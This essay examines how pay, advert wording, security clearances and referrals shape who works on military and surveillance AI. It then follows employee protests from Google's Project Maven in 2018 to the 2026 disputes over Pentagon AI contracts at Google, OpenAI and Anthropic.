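In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) used the recruitment drive to test whether higher pay attracts people who care less about public service. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the other 41 advertised 3,750.

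The drive attracted 2,254 applicants, who all took a three-hour exam. Those from the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. That gap is tiny, and people applying for a government job have a reason to sound public-spirited whatever the wage, but there is no sign that the higher wage deterred public-spirited people.

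In Uganda, the pay shown in a job advert changed who applied. BRAC, a large charity, recruits women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice and sell products such as soap for a small profit. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings shown on BRAC's recruitment leaflets. Some women read that they would earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000, and some at least 7,000. All three figures were within the range that existing promoters earned.

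Leaflets advertising the highest earnings attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest (J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*). But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. A separate group of women, who could not apply, read the same leaflets and described the job. Those who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put making money ahead of social goals, a view held by 40.3% of the comparison group.

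Promoters recruited with the highest figure also performed worse, and after two years they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Some may have left because they earned less than they had hoped, not because they cared less about health.

When the Zambian government was creating a new post for rural health workers, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). One poster emphasized serving the community, and the other emphasized the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Of the 2,457 applicants, 1,585 were eligible and came to an interview.

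Applicants who had seen the career poster had better exam results, and 25% of them hoped for a higher-ranked health job, compared with 19% of the others. The career-poster applicants also scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on a measure of attachment to their community, but chance could easily explain this gap because the researchers had only 48 districts to compare. In an earlier version of the paper, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014) concluded that the career poster had not displaced public-spirited applicants.

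The recruits all trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should reflect who was hired. Those recruited with the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

### When better offers attract less committed people

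The size of the offer and what applicants inferred from it probably explain much of the difference between Mexico and Uganda. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, while the highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost 29 times the lowest. The Ugandan women had little other information, so they inferred what the job was like from the pay. An engineer who sees an Anduril advert already knows what the company makes, and a high salary won't change that. Very high pay is riskier for a frontier lab that describes itself as working for humanity, because candidates could take it as a sign that the lab mainly wants to make money.

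The result also depends on whom the employer picks. Ashraf and colleagues point out that talented people usually have better alternatives, so they apply for a modestly paid public job only if they care a lot about it. Suppose a drone maker is recruiting from equal numbers of ordinary, good and outstanding engineers, who could earn 100, 130 and 160 elsewhere. Each engineer also values the company's mission at between 0 and 60, and these values are spread evenly at every level of ability. Engineers apply if the pay plus this value exceeds what they could earn elsewhere.

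| Pay offered | Average belief, ordinary applicants | Good applicants | Outstanding applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 35 | 50 | None apply | 39 |
| 110 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 36 |
| 165 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Raising the pay from 90 to 110 makes the average applicant less committed. But the best applicants are now outstanding engineers with an average belief of 55, up from good engineers with an average of 50. A company therefore gains both ability and commitment if it hires the best applicants, but loses commitment if it hires at random. Ashraf and colleagues think roughly this happened in Zambia, where interview panels mostly chose people with high exam scores.

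When pay is 165, everyone applies, and the best applicants believe in the mission no more than engineers in general do. The Zambian result is therefore a poor guide to frontier labs that compete for researchers by offering very high pay.

*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a later study of disease surveillance, found that changes to recruitment had little effect, but that pay incentives and community monitoring mattered.

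### Three words in a newspaper advert

An advert can also change who applies without any change in pay. The 24 male students in the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 had all answered an advert for "a psychological study of prison life". Psychologists led by Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned them to act as guards or prisoners, then stopped the planned two-week study after six days because some guards had become cruel. Zimbardo took this as evidence that a powerful situation can make ordinary people behave badly, but random assignment could not correct for who had answered the advert.

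Carnahan and McFarland, in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), tested how much the wording mattered. They placed almost the same advert as the original experiment, now offering $70 a day, in student newspapers at three universities in Kentucky and Tennessee. At three other universities, they left out the words "of prison life". They excluded applicants with a history of crime, fighting or mental illness, as the original researchers had tried to do. This left 30 volunteers from the prison advert and 61 from the other advert.

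The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance orientation and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), and lower on empathy and altruism. The largest gap was 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and most of the prison volunteers' averages were near the middle of the scale. A statistical model using all seven scores correctly predicted which advert a volunteer had answered in 80% of cases. Guessing "the general study" for everyone would have been right in 67% of cases.

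Volunteers might have exaggerated their toughness to get into a prison study. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked 149 other students to answer the questionnaire as if they were applying to one of the two studies. The two groups' scores did not differ, which suggests that the real volunteers had not exaggerated.

The prison advert also attracted far fewer people. The general advert drew its 61 volunteers in two weeks, but the prison advert drew only 18 over a longer period at its original three universities. The researchers then ran it at two universities that had already carried the general advert and recruited the other 12 there. The three words may have changed the mix of volunteers mainly by putting off gentler students. With so few universities, though, differences between campuses could account for some of the result.

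Carnahan and McFarland acknowledge that they could not know whether their volunteers would have been cruel, or whether the students of 1971 had the same traits. Personality scores did not predict which of the original guards behaved worst, but a dozen or so guards are too few to settle the question. Craig Haney and Zimbardo published a critique in 2009. McFarland and Carnahan replied that year in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, where they maintained that the prison experiment takes too little account of self-selection and selection by others.

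A Polish experiment supports the general point about wording but did not test the same traits. Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, invited people to discuss either ordinary events or a recent personal crisis. People who answered the ordinary invitation reported an average of 26 symptoms of personality disorders, compared with 31 for the crisis invitation. The average rose to 40 when the crisis invitation also asked for people in a low mood, though that wording openly asked for people who were unwell.

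### Citizenship and security clearance

Employers in high-stakes AI also have rules that exclude people whatever their motives. General Dynamics' *Software Engineer Entry Level*, a job advert for work that includes systems for launching guided weapons, requires US citizenship and a government security investigation. A US citizen who dislikes weapons but needs the money could take the job, while an Indian engineer with a US doctorate could not, even with a strong wish to defend the United States.

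Anduril asks even applicants for a recruiting job whether they are a "protected individual" under immigration law (Anduril's *Senior Recruiter, Emerging Talent SWE*). The term covers citizens, refugees and some permanent residents. The company probably asks because export rules restrict foreigners' access to military technology. This criterion is less strict than requiring citizenship, but it can still exclude people on temporary visas, including many foreign graduates of American universities.

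Palantir's *Software Engineer* advert, for a security post, asks for "willingness & eligibility to obtain a security clearance", so applicants do not need to have one already. The rule still excludes most foreigners, as well as citizens who would fail the investigation or refuse to undergo it. Some may refuse because they distrust intelligence agencies, so the rule could exclude a few of the people most likely to object to a surveillance product.

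Northrop Grumman's *Software Engineer (FORGE)* advert requires applicants to already hold a Secret clearance or to have held one within the past two years. Anduril's *Software Engineer, Intelligence Systems* advert requires only one to three years of experience, but also an active Top Secret clearance. Another Anduril advert with the same title adds a full polygraph examination. Civilians cannot apply for a clearance on their own, so nearly all of these candidates must have come from the armed forces, the government or another contractor.

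These companies are therefore choosing from people who have already been sorted once. Ruth could get such a job after two years at the drone maker, but her classmate at the medical-scan company could not, even if a war had changed the classmate's mind about weapons. People who left a first defense job in disgust might still hold a clearance, but few would apply.

### Referrals and invitations

Many companies ask their staff to recommend people they know. Because friends tend to resemble each other, these referrals can bring in recruits whose views differ from those of the profession as a whole, but they need not make a workforce more and more alike. Suppose half of all engineers favor autonomous weapons, but 60% of a drone maker's staff do. If 70% of the people each employee recommends share that employee's view, then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, of those recommended will favor such weapons.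 That is more than the 50% the company would expect from a random sample of engineers but less than the 60% it has now.

The result changes if employees who favor autonomous weapons recommend more people. If they make twice as many recommendations per person as their colleagues do, they make 75% of the total, and 60% of the people recommended will share their view. The company then stays at 60% indefinitely without anyone intending it. The share would rise only if these employees recommended even more people, or if interviewers preferred candidates who agreed with them.

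Palantir has used student networks in a similar way. In March 2026 it held a private recruitment event at Cornell University for about 30 students, organized through student project teams, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Palantir Hosts ‘Invite-Only’ Recruitment Event at Cornell, Requires NDA, ID to Attend* (2026). Attendees had to show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Project teams are a sensible place to look for skilled engineers, and Palantir could invite them without knowing their politics. But uninvited students who were unsure about the company could not drop in to hear the pitch and ask difficult questions, and those who attended had agreed not to discuss it with friends who had doubts.

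### Testing for commitment

Anduril's required qualifications for the intelligence systems job include "a genuine passion" for using technology to solve national security problems. Taken literally, this would exclude an engineer who is good at the work but indifferent to its purpose, as well as one who objects to it. But applicants can feign passion in an interview much more easily than they can fake a clearance, so such a requirement may do more to discourage honest doubters from applying than to help interviewers identify them.

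Interviewers may also give commitment little weight. In Zambia, being among the three applicants with the best exam results raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with about 3 to 7 points for being among the three most public-spirited. The panels chose this way even though they included local people who would depend on whoever they hired. An engineering manager with an urgent vacancy might care even less about motives, at least among candidates who do not openly object to the work.

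Frontier labs are freer to test for beliefs because most of their work doesn't require a clearance. Anthropic, for example, asks candidates how they would feel if their shares became worthless. This question could screen out people who want only money, but it could also favor people who have learned how the company's staff talk about safety.

### Political messages and technical contests

Palantir states its political views in its recruiting. Its posters at Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania began "A moment of reckoning has arrived for the West" and said that the company builds technology "to dominate" (Toscano, *Built to Dominate*). Alex Karp, its chief executive, has told people who are unhappy with its military and government work not to work there. "We want people who want to be on the side of the West," he said (Gordon, 2023, *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley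 workers*).

Palantir published a political manifesto in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its statement about cultures stood out because the company supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with technology, including an AI system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Karp calls himself a Democrat but also an "immigration skeptic", so the message should put off people who oppose deportations more than left-wing voters in general. In 2019, more than 1,200 students at 17 universities pledged not to work at Palantir because of its ICE contracts (#NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019)), though some of them would never have applied anyway.

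A blunt message can help both the company and the applicants by deterring some engineers who would otherwise join, discover that they disagreed with the company and quit within a year. Because these engineers never apply, the company has no record of their decision. The prison advert suggests that wording alone could noticeably change who applies, but a week of paid role-play is very different from a career. A company could test the effect by randomly assigning universities to receive either a political poster or one about an engineering problem, and then surveying the applicants before any interview.

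Anduril has tried broader appeals. In 2025, its "Don't work at Anduril" campaign targeted cities with many young technology workers, such as Boston, Atlanta and Seattle (Davis, 2025, *A Defense Startup With Billions in Contracts Launched a Recruiting Campaign*). In 2026, it announced a contest in which teams write software to race drones. Fortune (2026) reports that entrants need no professional credentials, the top ten teams share $500,000, and the highest scorer can skip the usual recruiting process and go straight to an interview.

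The contest should attract people who enjoy hard technical problems, including some who had never considered defense work. It could make Anduril's applicants more politically varied, while selecting for the curiosity that kept scientists at Los Alamos. Opponents of the company can make its applicants less varied. The steering committee of NixOS, an open-source software project, banned Anduril from recruiting on its forum after a long dispute over the company's adverts (*Anduril Industries' Electromagnetic Warfare Team is Hiring*). If the forum has more critics of the arms industry than most places do, the ban keeps the adverts from people who might have brought some doubt into the company.

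### Similar backgrounds and similar motives

No current figures seem to compare the sex, nationality and education of engineers at arms companies, surveillance companies and frontier labs. Anduril asks applicants about their race, veteran status and disabilities for government reporting, but keeps the answers confidential. RAND's 2021 figures on military service among engineers at contractors and in Silicon Valley are one of the few direct comparisons.

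Judging by the hiring rules, jobs that require a clearance will have almost no foreign staff, whereas frontier labs can recruit from abroad. Formal education may matter less than nationality, since Anduril accepts industry experience in place of a degree for its intelligence systems job.

Even complete figures would reveal little about motives. In Zambia, the people attracted by the two posters differed in ambition, although both groups were mostly farmers and had almost the same average age (25.7 and 26.0) and share of women (29% and 30%). The volunteers in the prison study were all male students aged 18 to 25, but those who answered different adverts had different personalities.

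People from different backgrounds can also want the same thing. A frontier lab could hire researchers from 40 countries who all believe that a careful company should build powerful AI first. Livermore hired only people who could get a security clearance, but Gusterson found former civil rights activists working there with evangelicals who expected the world to end in fire.

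## The Project Maven protest at Google

An employer cannot screen applicants for their views on a project that doesn't exist yet. Google's engineers had mostly joined to work on products such as search and email, and many of them objected when they found out in 2018 that the company was also working for the Pentagon.

The work was for Project Maven, which Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, had started in April 2017. According to Digital Trends, the Pentagon first wanted software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video. Such software finds objects in a frame, labels them (as vehicles or buildings, for example), and alerts a human analyst to look. The Maven software also tracked how objects moved, but it did not fire at anything. The Intercept (2019) reported that it helped Air Force analysts pick out targets.

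More than 100 companies attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Google began working on the project late that year without announcing it. Gizmodo (2018) reports that word spread among employees in late February 2018, shortly before the press broke the story.

### The letter and Google's response

Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to demand that Google cancel Maven immediately and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". In the letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed, they anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work and answered that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". They also predicted that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent.

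Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in their letter that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it. Google called the work "non-offensive" and told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year. The company also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have used without its help.

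In April, Greene told a staff meeting that she was sorry Google had signed the contract before it had ethical principles for such work. She promised that Google would take on no similar work until it had those principles, Fortune (2018) reported. Google also held debates with speakers for and against Maven.

By mid-May, about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Some objected to any military work, and others thought that humans, not algorithms, should analyze drone footage. They also complained that executives had stopped listening to staff. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity also contributed to some of the decisions to resign.

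On June 1, Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, attributed the decision to hopes of preventing a rebellion. The Intercept reported that the contract ran until March 2019. *Reports* (2018), a news item on Phys.org, says it ran until the end of 2019 but also describes an 18-month deal, which fits March better if work began in late 2017.

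Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Casilli (2018), who had signed a letter from academics supporting the protest, noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that Google would still work with the military. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract and ban warfare technology. Google let the contract run out instead, and its ban on weapons was narrower than the one they wanted, since warfare technology could include software for moving supplies to a battle.

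### What the signatures can show

*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, including dozens from senior engineers. Gizmodo put the number at nearly 4,000 in mid-May. *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018), which is sympathetic to the campaign, reports nearly 5,000 signers and dozens of resignations.

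Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018 (Alphabet, 2019). The three counts of signers are about 3.6%, 4.7% and 5.9% of that workforce, and a dozen resignations are 0.014%, or one employee in about 7,000. The shares for Google alone are slightly higher because Alphabet's total includes employees of its other companies.

About 95% of employees didn't sign the letter, but they didn't necessarily all accept Maven. Some approved of it, but others may not have seen the letter, may have had no opinion, or may have been afraid to sign a complaint addressed to their chief executive. Some may also have wanted Google to cancel Maven but not to rule out ever building warfare technology, and the letter didn't let them support one demand without the other.

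Assuming that nobody signed without objecting, objectors made up 4.7% of staff if all of them signed, but about 24% if only one in five did. The second figure is close to the share of AI professionals who felt negative about Pentagon projects in a CSET survey two years later, so it is plausible that many employees objected without signing.

Signature counts also depend on how a petition reaches people. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, started a separate petition against military work at several companies. It had 199 signatures when *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported on it soon after its launch, while more than 3,000 people had signed the letter inside Google. The Google letter had been circulating for longer and among colleagues, so the difference doesn't show that opposition was concentrated at Google.

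A Google spokesman said most people had signed the petition before the company could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Hundreds more signed between early April and mid-May, after Greene had defended the project, so the explanations did not satisfy everyone. But some early signers may have changed their minds without asking to have their names removed.

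Even less is known about Maven's supporters. Some people spoke in its favor at the debates, but the reports don't include how many employees agreed with them. They also don't cover the views of the engineers who wrote the software, who may have volunteered for the work. Google could have measured opposition to within about 3 percentage points by giving a secret ballot to 1,000 randomly chosen employees, if all of them had answered.

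### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that employees who dislike what their organization is doing can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty, or attachment to the organization, makes them slower to leave and leaves more time for voice to work.

Exit can weaken voice, as in Hirschman's example of state schools that compete with private ones. The parents who care most about quality are among the first to move their children, so the state schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Managers are therefore most likely to hear complaints when members can leave but don't do so at the first disappointment.

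Most of the protesters at Google used voice. Their complaints had influence partly because skilled engineers could easily find other jobs, and executives could not tell how many signers would leave. The dozen who resigned combined exit with voice by writing down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. One told Gizmodo that "the strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave". Rotblat had only exit, because he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

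Hirschman also discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Colleagues could treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they expected and then discounted. Debates like Google's could have the same effect if managers let people object without intending to change course, although Google did change course in this case.

Quitting and protesting both seem to have become less effective in the technology industry since then. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says the company responded by shutting down internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize. She also thinks layoffs have reduced their leverage (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Engineers who fear a long job search are less likely to be believed when they threaten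 to quit.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft in decades of American newspaper coverage. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each accounted for 22%. Quitting in protest appeared only after 2015. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, although the later decline may reflect newspapers losing interest. Abdalla considers recent efforts less successful than the Maven protest, partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel in response to worker pressure.

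### How departures and hiring change the share of objectors

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 object to military work. Each year 20% of the objectors and 10% of everyone else leave, and the company hires nobody. After three years, about 51 objectors (100 × 0.8³) and about 656 other employees (900 × 0.9³) remain, so the objectors' share of the staff has fallen from 10% to 7.2%.

More generally, if objectors leave at a yearly rate a and others at a rate b, then after t years

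odds of being an objector = starting odds × ((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))ᵗ

In the example, the odds fall by only a ninth each year, even though objectors are twice as likely to leave, because most people in both groups stay.

Hiring can offset this loss or deepen it. The table shows the share of objectors after three years if the company hires at the end of each year, either to stay at 1,000 employees or to grow by 20% a year.

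| Objectors among new recruits | Constant staff | Staff growing by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 13.9% |

If the staff stays at 1,000 and 10% of recruits are objectors, the share of objectors on staff keeps falling after the third year and eventually settles at about 5.3%. Keeping the share at 10% would require about 18% of recruits to be objectors. In the growing company, 59% of the staff after three years joined during that time, so who it hires matters more than who leaves.

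Google was in a similar position. Alphabet's workforce grew by 22% in the year to March 2019, to 103,459, a net gain of about 50 people a day. In the first quarter of 2018, Alphabet added 4,940 employees, more than the number who had signed the letter by mid-May, though about 2,000 of them came through a single deal.

The dozen who resigned were equivalent to about 0.3% of the signers, far below the 20% in the example. They could hardly have changed the balance of opinion at Google. Other objectors may have left quietly, but nobody seems to have counted them.

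Resignations can still have an indirect effect through recruitment. One employee who quit told Gizmodo they could no longer recommend Google to anyone. If friends tend to share views, the company would lose some potential recruits who also objected to military work. But once Google adopted the AI Principles, engineers who wanted to avoid weapons work had a new reason to apply. Without data on applicants' views before and after June 2018, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

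### Maven after Google's withdrawal

After its Maven contract ended, Google no longer provided image recognition for the project but would still rent out computers for it. In early 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker did not name the company but said that Google's internal ethics review had approved it.

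Palantir, one of the companies the employees' letter had warned Google against joining, later became Project Maven's main supplier. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the company won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the US military's major commands. In 2025, the Pentagon raised the system's contract ceiling to more than $1 billion.

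The number of users then doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A Pentagon official linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley was promoting the system, and his figure doesn't show how many of those targets the military would have struck without it.

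The military is still expanding its use of Maven. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider license for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1. Besides labeling drone video, the software combines intelligence from many sources to speed up targeting, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

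Google returned to defense work. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and made its Gemini models available to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

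### Whether the protest changed policy or moved the work

The protest affected Google. The company gave up a contract that its executives had hoped would grow more than twentyfold, and it kept its public pledge for six years and eight months. Executives may also have worried about customers or the brand, but the timing and the New York Times reporting both suggest that they were responding to the employees. The signers had asked for a permanent commitment but got a company policy, which a later management could withdraw without their consent.

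There is little sign that the protest restrained the Pentagon. More than 100 companies had attended the 2017 event, so the Pentagon was likely to find a replacement for Google soon. Losing Google's engineers may have delayed Maven or made its early software worse, but the published accounts are inconclusive, and the project still grew later.

This outcome fits the second Zurich experiment, in which someone else took the harmful job when a person refused it. In their letter, the signers asked Google to stay out of "the business of war" but did not promise that this would stop the drone program. People who mainly want to avoid taking part can reasonably count such a withdrawal as a success, but people who want fewer drone strikes cannot.

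It is harder to judge whether Maven also moved to more willing people. Palantir recruits openly for military work, so its staff as a whole are probably more favorable to Maven than Google's were. But Google had 85,000 employees and could easily have found a few dozen engineers happy to work on drone video, so the people writing the code may have been equally willing at both companies.

Google and Palantir may have differed more in their other employees than in the engineers who worked on Maven. At Google, a small team's project became a public controversy because thousands of employees who weren't working on it found out and objected. A similar project at Palantir would surprise few employees, and most of those likeliest to protest would have declined to join. Moving Maven to Palantir could therefore have reduced internal opposition even if the engineers building it held the same views as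 those at Google.

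## Protests and resignations since 2024

Google's next big dispute with its staff concerned Israel. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centers in Israel and supply cloud storage to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google had ended its part in Project Maven by letting a contract expire, but the Nimbus terms made it much harder to concede to staff.

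### Dismissals over work for Israel

In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California to demand that the company drop Nimbus. Google dismissed 28 people, and the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid soon put the total at about 50. Alphabet had about 180,000 employees, so 50 people were roughly 0.03% of its staff. Google kept the contract and has said that its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

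Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021. According to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, he thought success in his field meant a job at a big technology company, and he considered Microsoft one of the "lesser evil" ones. He worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and later discovered that it supplied the Israeli military with AI tools. He helped start a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid and organized a vigil on the Microsoft campus in October 2024. Microsoft fired him by phone the next day.

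In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The staff campaign may have contributed to the decision, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the newspaper's report.

Google lost some of the few employees who were willing to organize openly, and everyone else saw that they could be fired for protesting. Fifty dismissals could hardly have changed the average opinion of 180,000 people, so if fewer employees protest afterward, that doesn't mean fewer object.

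### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the US military used in its most sensitive work. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". The difference matters because agencies can legally, for example, buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which legal experts told Nolan amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

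Defense officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, and they worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*). A person could therefore side with the Pentagon without wanting either of the uses Anthropic ruled out.

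The Pentagon gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept its terms. Anthropic refused, and the government canceled the company's contracts and labeled it a "supply-chain risk". Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. A judge later called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

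Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the day before that the company shared Anthropic's limits. After protests from employees and customers, he apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Before the 2026 dispute, engineers who objected to autonomous weapons had little reason to prefer one frontier lab's promises to another's. Afterwards, they knew that Anthropic had kept to its limits despite serious consequences, so more of them may now apply there.

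### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On February 26, the day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their employers to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A public count of signatures can also correct employees who underestimate their colleagues' concern. In the survey of computer science students, respondents thought their peers were much less concerned about military work than they were themselves.

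The organizers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. By that evening, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so people at OpenAI were at least five times as likely to sign. That doesn't show that AI researchers at OpenAI felt more strongly, because Alphabet also employs many people who don't work on AI.

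Nearly 900 people had signed by March 10, about 0.4% of the two workforces. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, quit in protest at the Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

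In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract includes a statement that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the statement does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

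About 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified work, and the number of signatories reached about 1,000 by early May. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that about 20 directors and vice presidents signed under their own names. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

| Date | Employer | Demand | People involved and share of staff | Outcome | Departures |
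|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Google | Drop Project Nimbus | About 50 dismissed (0.03%) | Google kept the contract | All were dismissals |
| From October 2024 | Microsoft | Stop supplying Israel's military | No reliable count | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit in 2025 | Dismissals, including Nasr's |
| February to March 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 900 signers (0.4%) | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon | None known from the letter itself |
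| March 2026 | OpenAI | More deliberation about the same two uses | 1 (about 0.01%) | OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its deal | Kalinowski resigned |
| April to October 2026 | Google, including DeepMind | Reject classified military work | About 1,000 signers (0.5%) | Google kept the deal | At least three resignations, and reports of others |

The share of Alphabet's staff who signed the 2026 letter was about a tenth of the share who had signed the Maven letter by mid-May 2018. Opposition may not have fallen nearly as much. Google never announced the deal internally, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter. Employees also found it harder to organize than in 2018, after layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists.

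Google also had less reason to give in. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed that refusing could harm a company.

In March, the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the Maven protest and because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. They feared that Google could back out again. This worry gives the Pentagon a reason to prefer suppliers whose staff are unlikely to object, so protest at one company could send more military work to companies like Palantir that recruit people who want to do it.

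### Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori

Alex Turner worked on AI safety as a research scientist at DeepMind. He has written much more about why he left than why he joined, but he thought of DeepMind as an experiment in responsible corporate governance. Its founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes, and in 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons (Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*).

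Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal officers shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the immigration agencies involved. He doubted that a petition, or even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers, would work. He thought Google would listen only to a few people it could not easily replace, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. Dean had publicly criticized immigration enforcement and had signed the 2018 pledge.

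Once the Pentagon began pressuring AI companies, Turner focused on preventing a military deal. He posted an appeal in an internal discussion channel and privately asked the colleagues who reacted with a heart to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two. He also persuaded Dean to sign the brief supporting Anthropic.

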